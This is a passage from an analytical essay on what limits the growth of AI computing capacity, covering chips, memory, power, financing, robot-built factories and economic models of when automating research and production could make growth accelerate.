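Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that calculations per watt improve about 40 percent a year. The largest site on Epoch's list of planned data centers, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the doubling time for power will have lengthened to about 16 months. The list includes only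 projects already under construction, so a site that breaks ground soon could still be larger by then.

### Growth from a larger share

AI companies' computing power has recently grown faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI could outpace the world's stock because it used only 10 to 15 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and it and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent.

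If the two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, little will be left to bid away from other users, and the two companies can grow only as fast as the industry. Research compute at the leading companies has grown partly because they outbid other users, so its growth is a poor guide to how fast factories could supply all of those companies.

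AI chips have similar room to grow in the fabs. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that become processors. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. If AI's use of wafers grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 100 percent in a little over two years. Reaching that limit will probably take longer, because newer chips get more computing out of each wafer.

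### From an order to a working chip

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the data. Advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. These delays apply even when every factory has spare capacity.

A new fab takes years to build and bring into production. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. In January 2026, TSMC announced that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand capacity, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. But money spent on a new fab in 2026 may not produce any chips before 2029. Until then, AI companies can get more logic wafers mostly by outbidding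 phone makers.

Spending can sometimes relieve a bottleneck quickly. Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased as TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 37,000 a year later and 70,000 by the end of 2025. Packaging lines are much simpler to build than leading-edge fabs.

The shortage then moved to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that the four designers used nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory now makes up about two thirds of what designers spend on components.

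Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines from ASML. This would remove one obstacle, since a memory maker may hesitate to build a plant it will regret if demand falls. But ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, so paying for one adds to the world's capacity only if ASML can build an extra machine. Otherwise, another buyer has to wait longer for theirs.

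### Power and buildings

Data centers take less time to build than fabs. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Colossus 2 was meant to reach a gigawatt in 12 months and that five sites of that size were due to open during the year. A company can also build at several sites at once. Anthropic's partners are developing five, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware.

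Electricity is harder to obtain. In 2025, buyers of large gas turbines and high-voltage transformers were waiting several years for delivery, and a new grid connection could take as long. These delays make land with a large power connection much more valuable than an empty field, and they help explain why many companies want to generate their own electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) has tracked more than 350 proposals since 2021 for campuses that would use over 100 megawatts. Developers of the largest campuses, which would use several gigawatts, plan to build and run their own power supply off the grid. They would not need to wait for a connection, though they would still have to wait for turbines.

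Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and calculations per watt rise 40 percent a year, power demand grows almost 1.8-fold a year. It would pass 160 gigawatts in 2028, about a third of the average load on the US grid.

Memory is probably a tighter limit than power now. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by the end of that year it took only weeks. Chips installed that quickly were not waiting for electricity. This is indirect evidence from one company, and firms avoid ordering chips they can't power. Still, a memory shortage that lasts through 2027 would limit the number of chips even if every site were ready. Advanced logic may be the next limit, as Rubin moves to a newer process and AI takes a larger share of wafers.

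Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times. If the trend at the time of the estimate had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. The longer lead times move this to about 2035. Growth in the computing capacity of the largest single site hasn't yet slowed in this way, but the list of very large sites for 2028 is shorter, as we would expect if a slowdown were coming.

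### Can anyone pay for it?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs up to $50 billion, including the chips. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and its partners have since raised nearly that much in debt.

Most of the money went through a company set up for the purpose. It is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

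The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital "the primary bottleneck" in an article about a panel of cloud-company executives. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion to meet. The two views concern different amounts of money. Investors will evidently lend $50 billion to a fast-growing company if Broadcom and Google share the risk. It is unclear whether they would lend a hundred times as much, because even Broadcom and Google can guarantee only so much debt.

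Spending is already very large compared with revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its annualized revenue in May was more than $47 billion. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has also committed to much more spending, including multi-gigawatt deals signed with Amazon and Google in April and an agreement to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity in Memphis. Anthropic is evidently counting on much higher revenue. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest established technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

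Eventually the size of the economy limits spending. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Suppose it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, roughly the historical trend.

| Growth in new compute each year | Required growth in spending | Spending in 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.1-fold | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion |
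| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | $1.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 1.3-fold | none | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

The whole industry would have to spend most of US GDP by 2030 to keep up OpenAI's recent fourfold pace. At the current 2.5-fold pace, it would reach that limit only a few years later. In the last row, compute grows only because chips improve.

Bruegel, an economic research institute in Brussels, made this argument in 2024, when it warned that AI investment would become unaffordable within a decade if models kept growing at the same pace. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in compute for pretraining, the main training run. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the ceiling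 on spending would rise, and the economy-wide loop, which is now weak, would begin to work. Otherwise, AI companies can outgrow the economy for only a few more years.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how such a slowdown would affect AI capabilities. In its model, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, because investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper finds that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

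The model assumes there is no self-sustaining software loop, so it can't help decide whether one exists, but it does show how much depends on compute without one. Recent data fit its central relationship poorly. METR first estimated that task length doubled about every seven months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months, even though growth in new computing capacity has slowed since 2023. The leading companies' rising share of the world's chips may explain part of the difference.

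### Local opposition to data centers

Developers who can afford to build a data center may still be denied permission. Some local governments in the United States have rejected proposed data centers or paused new projects. Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

When a town rejects a data center, the developer can look for another town, so the number of chips in the world doesn't fall. With hundreds of proposals under way, most local rejections probably move projects rather than prevent them. But sites with a good power connection are scarce, so losing one is a bigger setback than losing an ordinary piece of land. State or national restrictions would also be much harder to avoid than local ones. Generating power on site could address complaints about utility bills, but burning gas to do it would worsen complaints about air pollution.

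### What it costs to build quickly

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy and combines many of these factors. In the model, more compute and better algorithms let AI take over more tasks, which raises output and makes further investment worthwhile. GATE calculates how much to invest from what the investment would earn, instead of taking spending as given. It also includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. For example, contractors charge more for rushed work, new crews make more mistakes, and suppliers raise their prices.

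Economists often assume that the extra cost per unit rises in proportion to the speed of expansion. In a common version, a unit of new capacity costs

1 + (φ/2) · (I/K)

times its normal price. I is the capacity added in a year, K the existing stock, and φ (phi) sets how expensive haste is. With φ at 1, adding 20 percent to the stock in a year costs 10 percent extra. Growing the stock 2.5-fold means adding 150 percent, which costs 75 percent extra. Growing it fourfold means adding 300 percent at two and a half times the normal price. The fourfold expansion adds twice as much capacity as the 2.5-fold one but costs almost three times as much.

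These costs weaken the economic loop. At 2.5-fold growth, one percent more spending buys only about 0.7 percent more new capacity in this example, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' condition assumes one percent. φ is hard to estimate because very few industries have more than doubled their capacity every year for long.

GATE is an interactive tool from Epoch AI whose forecasts of investment, automation and growth depend on the parameters users choose. 80,000 Hours uses it as the main example of a slower takeoff, in which chips and robots contribute more than algorithms and growth accelerates over 5 to 20 years instead of within months. That timescale is plausible for a model in which most of the growth depends on factory production, but the later part of the period relies on robots as well as chips.

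### What better planning could speed up

Automated engineers could speed up the thinking and paperwork involved in building fabs and power plants. They could design plants, compare sites, write permit applications and do the technical studies for grid connections. They could also schedule deliveries so that crews don't wait for parts, and help fabs diagnose machines that keep failing. Better demand forecasts might matter even more, since memory makers could have avoided part of the current shortage by starting to build earlier.

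Suppose a data center takes 24 months to complete, including eight for design, studies and permits, and AI cuts those eight months to one. The site then opens seven months sooner. If this happens at every new site and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the world has about 1.7 times as much compute at any given date as it would have had otherwise.

Whether growth also becomes faster depends on what was limiting it. If companies were waiting for income from one site to pay for the next, a shorter wait speeds up every round. For example, if each round doubles capacity, shortening the round from 24 to 17 months raises growth from 41 to 63 percent a year. If the limit was the number of electricians or lithography machines, a shorter wait produces only a one-time gain.

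Some construction and manufacturing time is hard to eliminate through planning. Epoch AI assumes that once a data center has a roof, workers need about 150 days to finish the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Wafers still have to pass through hundreds of steps in a fab, and utilities have to build power lines. Good schedules and instructions could help crews waste less time, and might let less experienced workers do more of the work. But once all the crews and machines are busy, faster growth requires more of both, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes about four years.

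## What changes when machines also build the chips, power plants and factories?

An economy short of electricians can't quickly get more of them, but if robots could do the wiring, factories could build more robots. In the production loop, AI and robots do all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, so the economy can expand its labor supply as it expands its stock of machinery, by building more.

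### Growth from copying machines

Today, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines. In a standard textbook economy, where a third of all income goes to the owners of machinery, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, but it doubles the number of machines that wear out each year. Eventually all investment goes into replacements, and growth stops unless technology improves.

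If machines can do every job, twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe this case with the equation

dK/dt = s · A · K − δ · K

K is now the whole stock of machines, from robots to fabs and power plants. A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and δ (delta) is the share of machines that wear out each year. Dividing the yearly change in K by K gives a growth rate of s · A − δ, which doesn't depend on how many machines already exist. The stock therefore grows exponentially at a steady rate, even without new ideas.

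If 10 percent of machines wear out each year, the stock doubles in the following times.

| Machines that one machine builds in a year (A) | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | A fifth reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 4.6 years | never |
| 1 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 2.3 years |

Rich economies now invest roughly a fifth of their output. At that rate even productive machines would multiply slowly, so the speed of growth depends as much on how people divide output between consumption and investment as on the technology. Investors would have a strong reason to save, since a machine that builds a copy of itself every year earns a return of almost 100 percent.

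Growth accelerates only if A rises. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots whose number doubles one year and triples the next. They also show that it is enough for machines to build more machines, even if people still do much of the work in services such as teaching and nursing.

### Automating production or research

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. The thousandth copy of a machine is no harder to build than the first, but new ideas get harder to find. If people still do the production, resources for research grow only as fast as technology improves, and growth sustains itself only if the return to research, r, is at least 1.

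For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek use an r of about one third. At that value, automating research raises long-run productivity growth from a third of population growth to half of it. If the population grows 1 percent a year, productivity growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Research alone might still cause an explosion, because r is much higher for chips and software. Even a temporary burst of research could be large. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations per second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Such a burst might also produce the robots that automate production.

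When machines do both the research and the industrial production, growth can accelerate even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.5 and copying alone makes compute grow 40 percent a year. Research labor then doubles twice as often as compute, or about once a year. Its discoveries also raise A, so growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's model, this happens with any r above zero, as long as natural resources don't run short. Automating industry would therefore make it much less important whether r exceeds 1, which is the main uncertainty about the software loop.

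### From coached workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe in *The Industrial Explosion* how an economy might reach the point where machines build the chips, power plants and factories. In the first stage, which needs no robots, manual workers wear cameras and microphones while AI watches their work, gives them instructions and coordinates whole projects. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They attribute a factor of two to better workers, three to better-run firms, and another two to office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

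The factor of three is the least convincing. It comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, which may also have better equipment or products. The estimate also fits some industries badly. Chip fabs, steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so even perfect operators couldn't increase their output tenfold. Construction has more room for improvement.

The gain also happens only once, because the number of people to coach is limited. A tenfold increase in the supply of new chips would equal about two and a half years of growth at the recent pace.

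In the next stage, robots gradually take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole can reproduce. They don't expect a single robot to build a copy of itself. The number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double, with people doing most of the work.

### How long would the first doubling take?

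Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly manufacturers could double their physical capital with today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value (the note prints billions by mistake). If all of that value were new factories and machines, manufacturers would double their capital in 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. After allowing for construction times and the cost of labor, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

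This estimate leaves out capital outside manufacturing. A factory buys its metal and electricity from mines and power plants, which would have to double too. Suppose manufacturers contribute 60 percent of the value of a new machine, and the other 40 percent comes from industries that need $4 of capital for every dollar of value they add in a year. The starting figure then rises from 2.1 to 2.8 years. These shares are illustrative, but mining and power need a lot of equipment, so including them probably raises the estimate.

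Manufacturing also includes food and medicines. A drug factory may add a lot of value with little equipment, but it can't build machines. And the estimate assumes that factories reinvest everything they produce. The manufacturing figures imply an A of about 0.48, so if owners reinvested only a fifth of output, new machines would barely replace the ones that wore out.

The second estimate compares the value of a humanoid robot's work with the robot's cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and performs as well as the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

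Davidson and Hadshar point out that this estimate is too low, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A factory might normally pay for itself over ten years, but if the number of robots has to double in one year, the first year's robots must cover the whole cost. Building the factory quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and replacing engineers and managers with AI brings it back to about one year.

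Wages are also a poor guide here because a worker earns $40,000 with the help of buildings, tools and vehicles that someone else paid for, and a robot would need them too. The robot's labor would also lose value as millions of other robots offered the same services. Davidson and Hadshar rightly give less weight to estimates based on wages. A first doubling in one to three years seems more defensible than one in a few months, provided that owners reinvest nearly everything.

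If self-copying factories doubled the stock of machines every year and each dollar's worth of chips improved by 30 percent a year, compute would grow 2.6-fold a year, close to the present rate of about 2.5-fold. But self-copying factories could keep up that pace for longer, because the economy that pays for the chips would grow too.

Robot growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, as experience and research make robots cheaper. If the growth rate doubles every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before, and the number of robots in the equations becomes infinite in about five years. If the growth rate doubles every five doublings instead, this takes about eight years.

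Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on robots, so they use data from other industries. Their figure of three comes from the whole economy and is the inverse of an r of one third. The return to research therefore still affects how quickly growth accelerates, though it no longer determines whether growth accelerates.

The last proposed stage is nanotechnology, with machines that would copy themselves within weeks or days. The evidence that copying can be this fast is mostly biological. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. But a fruit fly builds its offspring from food that other organisms have made, whereas a factory has to start with ore.

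### Making every part

Machines can copy themselves without outside help only if they can make all their own parts and the tools that make those parts. Engineers call this closure. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a factory that would reproduce on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" with robots to mine the soil, chemical plants to refine it, and workshops to turn the materials into more machines, all under a roof of solar cells.

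The seed would make 100 tons of its own machinery a year, which corresponds to an A of 1 with full reinvestment. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that if all the machines helped build new ones, annual output could reach a million tons after ten years. After 18 years it would exceed 4 billion tons, about as much as all human industry produced at the time.

Freitas and Zachary also explain when closure is possible. Designers list the parts of a factory, add the machines needed to make those parts, and then list the parts of the new machines. If 1,000 kinds of parts require 900 new kinds, those require 810 more, and so on, the list ends at 10,000 kinds. If each part requires at least one new kind on average, the list never ends. Even a factory that can make every part may make too few of them or make them too slowly.

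Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible. Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96 percent closure, a 100-ton factory needs only four tons of imports. But the factory can grow only as fast as its imports. After it had doubled ten times, the next doubling would require about 4,100 tons of parts from Earth.

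The world economy already has closure, meaning that its machines and workers together make every machine in it. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that nothing smaller than the entire economy can physically reproduce itself today. So for machines on Earth to reproduce without people, only the human work at each step still needs to be automated.

In 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a factory in which robots would build other robots, with only 100 people supervising them. Such a plant saves labor, but it can't multiply by itself while people elsewhere mine the metal, make the electronics and build the next plant. Freitas and Gilbreath thought it highly unlikely that machines would replace everyone in industry in the near term, partly because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected.

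### Are chips the hardest part?

Microelectronics were already listed as vitamin parts in 1981, and they have become much harder to make since. The NASA team allowed about seven tons for the equipment to make them. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines now weighs more than the entire 100-ton seed. A fab also needs hundreds of other machines, ultrapure chemicals and replacement parts from specialized suppliers.

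However, a product can be very hard to make and still need little human labor. In a modern fab, carriers on overhead tracks move the wafers, and machines process them automatically. People mostly install, maintain and repair the equipment. Building lithography machines may be harder to automate than running them, because skilled technicians assemble them and ASML makes relatively few. Robots would have fewer examples to learn from than in a car factory, and replacing the technicians would save less money.

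In a feedback loop meant to produce more AI researchers, chip production is the worst part to leave unautomated, because those researchers run on chips. Robots need only a few chips each, so they could multiply for a long time using chips that people made. If robots built everything except lithography machines, buildings and electricity would become cheap, but the number of advanced chips would still depend on how many machines ASML's technicians could assemble.

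### What robots can do in late 2026

Factories already use millions of robots, mostly arms that repeat fixed movements. Construction is much less automated because every site is different and changes from day to day. Specialized machines can drill ceilings or mark out floors, but people still do most of the work.

Humanoid robots might eventually fill such gaps, since they could use tools and buildings designed for people. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports a Counterpoint Research estimate that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where robots contribute little to building chips, power plants or factories.

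Manufacturers are preparing to make many more robots. *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in September where it aims to make more than 10,000 industrial robots a year. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot in California and may ship it to customers in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

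Customers are more cautious. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

Robots are still unreliable in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in which robots from the company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior. A robot that fails almost half the time still needs a person nearby, and mistakes in a fab are more expensive than mistakes in housework.

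At the third-quarter pace, companies would ship about 64,000 humanoids a year. If shipments doubled every year, they would take more than seven years to reach 10 million a year. Converting car factories could shorten this, and Tesla is converting part of one. But the robots also have to become good enough to build factories, and the number shipped is a poor measure of that. Trammell and Korinek mention unpublished work by one of them that examined the supply chains for robots and computers and found little evidence of a growth explosion so far.

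### Materials, energy and land

Self-copying machines would still need raw materials, energy and space. Trammell and Korinek represent these as a fixed resource called land. Suppose 5 percent of all income goes to land, a little more than goes to natural resources today, and the rest goes to machines. Doubling the machines then raises output by 93 percent instead of 100. This shortfall compounds, so growth can't continue forever unless technology also improves.

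When machines also build the chips, power plants and factories, output can grow quickly even if productivity grows slowly. Long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by land's share of income. If that share is 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would support 20 percent growth in output, compared with about 1.5 percent in an economy where machines earn only a third of income. If machines also do all the research, growth accelerates whenever the returns to research, r, are above 0.05.

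This is reassuring only if land's share stays small. When nothing can replace a scarce resource, its share rises until growth depends entirely on using the resource more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek note that other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run but much better in the long run. An economy that doubles every year would have little time to adjust, so the problem may be harder than past experience suggests.

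Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or dug more mines. But mines are slow to open. If demand doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, mining companies must always have seven times their current capacity under construction. Robots could do the digging, but finding the deposits first can take a decade.

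Energy is a firmer limit. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. If industry could use 5 percent of that sunlight, energy use could grow about 250-fold, or eight doublings. Output could grow further if machines became more efficient.

Davidson and Hadshar get a much larger number. They divide 5 percent of sunlight by the 100 watts a human body uses and find enough energy for 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids companies had ever built. But this leaves no energy for the factories, mines and data centers. Solar panels that convert a fifth of sunlight into electricity would also have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface, which is most of its land area. People would presumably object long before that. Fusion could save land, but using much more energy than the Earth receives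 from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on.

Solar power could also limit the speed of growth, because a panel may take a year or more to generate the energy used to make it. Gas or nuclear power could support the early doublings if robots could build the plants quickly enough.

None of these limits rules out several doublings of industry, and eight doublings would make it 256 times as large. The limits are better arguments against endless growth than against a period of very fast growth.

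### The slowest-improving machine

Davidson and Hadshar base their projections of accelerating growth on the falling cost of robots, but they acknowledge that other equipment may improve more slowly and limit the gains. If a tenth of the cost of a new factory comes from machines that never get cheaper, the factory can become at most ten times cheaper, and the growth rate can rise at most about tenfold. After that, growth would continue exponentially at a constant rate.

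Engineers might find a substitute for the slow machine, and AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for one. A machine that robots can't build at all is a bigger problem, because all of industry can then grow only as fast as people can build that machine, unless the factories can manage with fewer of them.

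## How much of each sector must be automated before growth accelerates?

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that AI does all of a given kind of work or none of it. In practice, AI will probably do part of the work in many industries at once. Davidson and colleagues calculate how large those parts must be for growth to accelerate in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which combines the software, chip-technology, production and economic loops in one model.

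### Four sectors and one stock of chips

The model divides the economy into four sectors. Software research raises software efficiency, S. Hardware research raises H, the computing power that a dollar of chips provides. General research raises A, the productivity of everything else. The fourth sector produces final output, Y, meaning all goods and services. It includes fabs, power plants and construction, so using a robot in a fab counts as automating final output.

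AI does a fraction f of the tasks in each sector (fS, fH, fA and fY), and people do the rest. The economy spends part of its output on chips, and doubling output doubles the number of chips it buys. Doubling H doubles the computing power each dollar buys. AI labor is still compute times software efficiency, so its long-run growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of S, H and Y.

To find when the feedback sustains itself, suppose AI labor rises by one percent. Research effort on software then rises by fS percent, which eventually improves software by fS · rS percent, where rS is the return to software research. Similarly, hardware improves by fH · rH percent.

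Higher output also funds more ordinary machinery, which raises output further. If capital earns a share α of all income, this reinvestment multiplies any gain by 1/(1−α). General research therefore adds fA · rA/(1−α) percent to output. AI workers who produce goods directly add (1−α) · fY percent at first, because labor earns a share 1−α of income. Reinvestment then raises that gain to fY percent.

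Growth accelerates by itself if these gains add up to more than the one percent that started them:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues take rS to be about 1 and rH about 5, based on the records of human research discussed earlier. The last coefficient comes to 0.53, which is what we get if rA is 0.32 and capital earns 40 percent of income. The condition becomes approximately

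1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

| Where AI does part of the work | Share of tasks needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research equally | 17% |
| General research only | not enough even at 100% |
| Final output only | 100% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |

Automating software research alone reaches the threshold for accelerating growth only when AI does all of it. Automating final output alone also requires 100 percent, at which point self-copying machines make the economy grow at a steady rate until research improves them. But the effects of automating different sectors add up, so if AI did half of software research, it would need to do only a tenth of hardware research to reach the threshold.

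In this model, automating physical production contributes to accelerating growth but isn't required for it. With fY at zero and all research automated, the sum is about 6.5. Most of that comes from the return of 5 in hardware research. This is also the number most open to doubt, because AI that replaces human researchers would still have to test its ideas on real wafers.

If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors, the sum is 1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.53 + 1), or about 1.33. The table below shows how this result and the 13 percent threshold change if returns are as low as 0.7 for software and 1.7 for hardware, which the evidence discussed earlier does not rule out.

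| Return to software research | Return to hardware research | Threshold with equal automation | Sum with full software automation and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 14% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 24% | 1.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 25% | 0.86 |

When all sectors are automated equally, the threshold stays fairly low in every row. The case that depends mainly on software is more fragile, and its growth no longer accelerates in the last row.

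### From a threshold to a date

Automation can raise growth a lot without reaching the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect grows faster than the share of tasks automated because each gain feeds back into the next. At 8 percent the sum is 0.6, so the feedback multiplies an outside increase in AI labor by 2.5, compared with about 10 at 12 percent.

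The time until growth becomes fast, however, varies widely above the threshold. In the simulations, output becomes infinite after about 16 years if AI does 15 percent of tasks in every sector and after about 9 years if it does 20 percent, but this can take many decades if automation is just above the threshold. If software is fully automated and AI does 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, it takes about 6 years.

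That last case diverges sooner than the 20 percent case, although its sum is lower (1.33 compared with 1.51). The date of divergence depends on both how far the sum exceeds 1 and how fast the sectors are growing at the start. Software already improves far faster than the wider economy grows, so a loop that runs mainly through software presumably starts at a much higher growth rate.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends on the form of the equation. When economists make the pace of progress proportional to a power of the technology level, A, any faster-than-exponential growth becomes infinite in finite time. If the pace is instead proportional to A · log(A), growth is still faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. The two equations would be hard to tell apart using historical data, so the prediction that growth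 will accelerate is more reliable than any predicted date for infinite growth.

### What if people hold up the rest?

All of these thresholds assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. More of one task can then always make up for less of another, so unlimited AI labor would produce unlimited output. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks and its labor grows a millionfold, the sector produces six times as much, even though people do the other 87 percent no faster than before.

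This is hard to believe of most real work. A million extra programmers would not help a chip company much if the same few technicians had to test every design. When the elasticity, σ, is below 1, the tasks left to people cap the whole sector. If AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks, the sector can produce at most

(1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

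times as much as people could produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling if σ = 0.3 | Ceiling if σ = 0.7 | Ceiling if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.2 | 1.6 | none |
| 50% | 2.7 | 10 | none |
| 90% | 27 | 2,200 | none |
| 99% | 720 | 4.6 million | none |

At 13 percent automation, where growth starts to explode in the model, output could rise by only about a fifth if σ is 0.3. Davidson and colleagues call this effect "endogenous dampening", because extra AI workers become less useful as they increasingly outnumber the people whose work they depend on. They think such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The 13 percent threshold therefore assumes no bottlenecks, and the speed of automation matters more than its level when they exist.

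Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already found that growth depends heavily on this elasticity. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and σ is 1. Incomes then become infinite in finite time if one percent more ideas raises output by more than half a percent. With σ below 1, this doesn't happen in the same economy. Automating more of research gives the economy a one-time boost, and if ideas are also getting harder to find, long-run growth returns to its old rate.

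### How fast automation has to advance

When σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking toward zero. Aghion and colleagues work out what happens if that share shrinks at a steady rate. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks every year, for example, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling on what they can achieve then rises by about 11 percent a year. That supports steady exponential growth but not acceleration, even though the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent.

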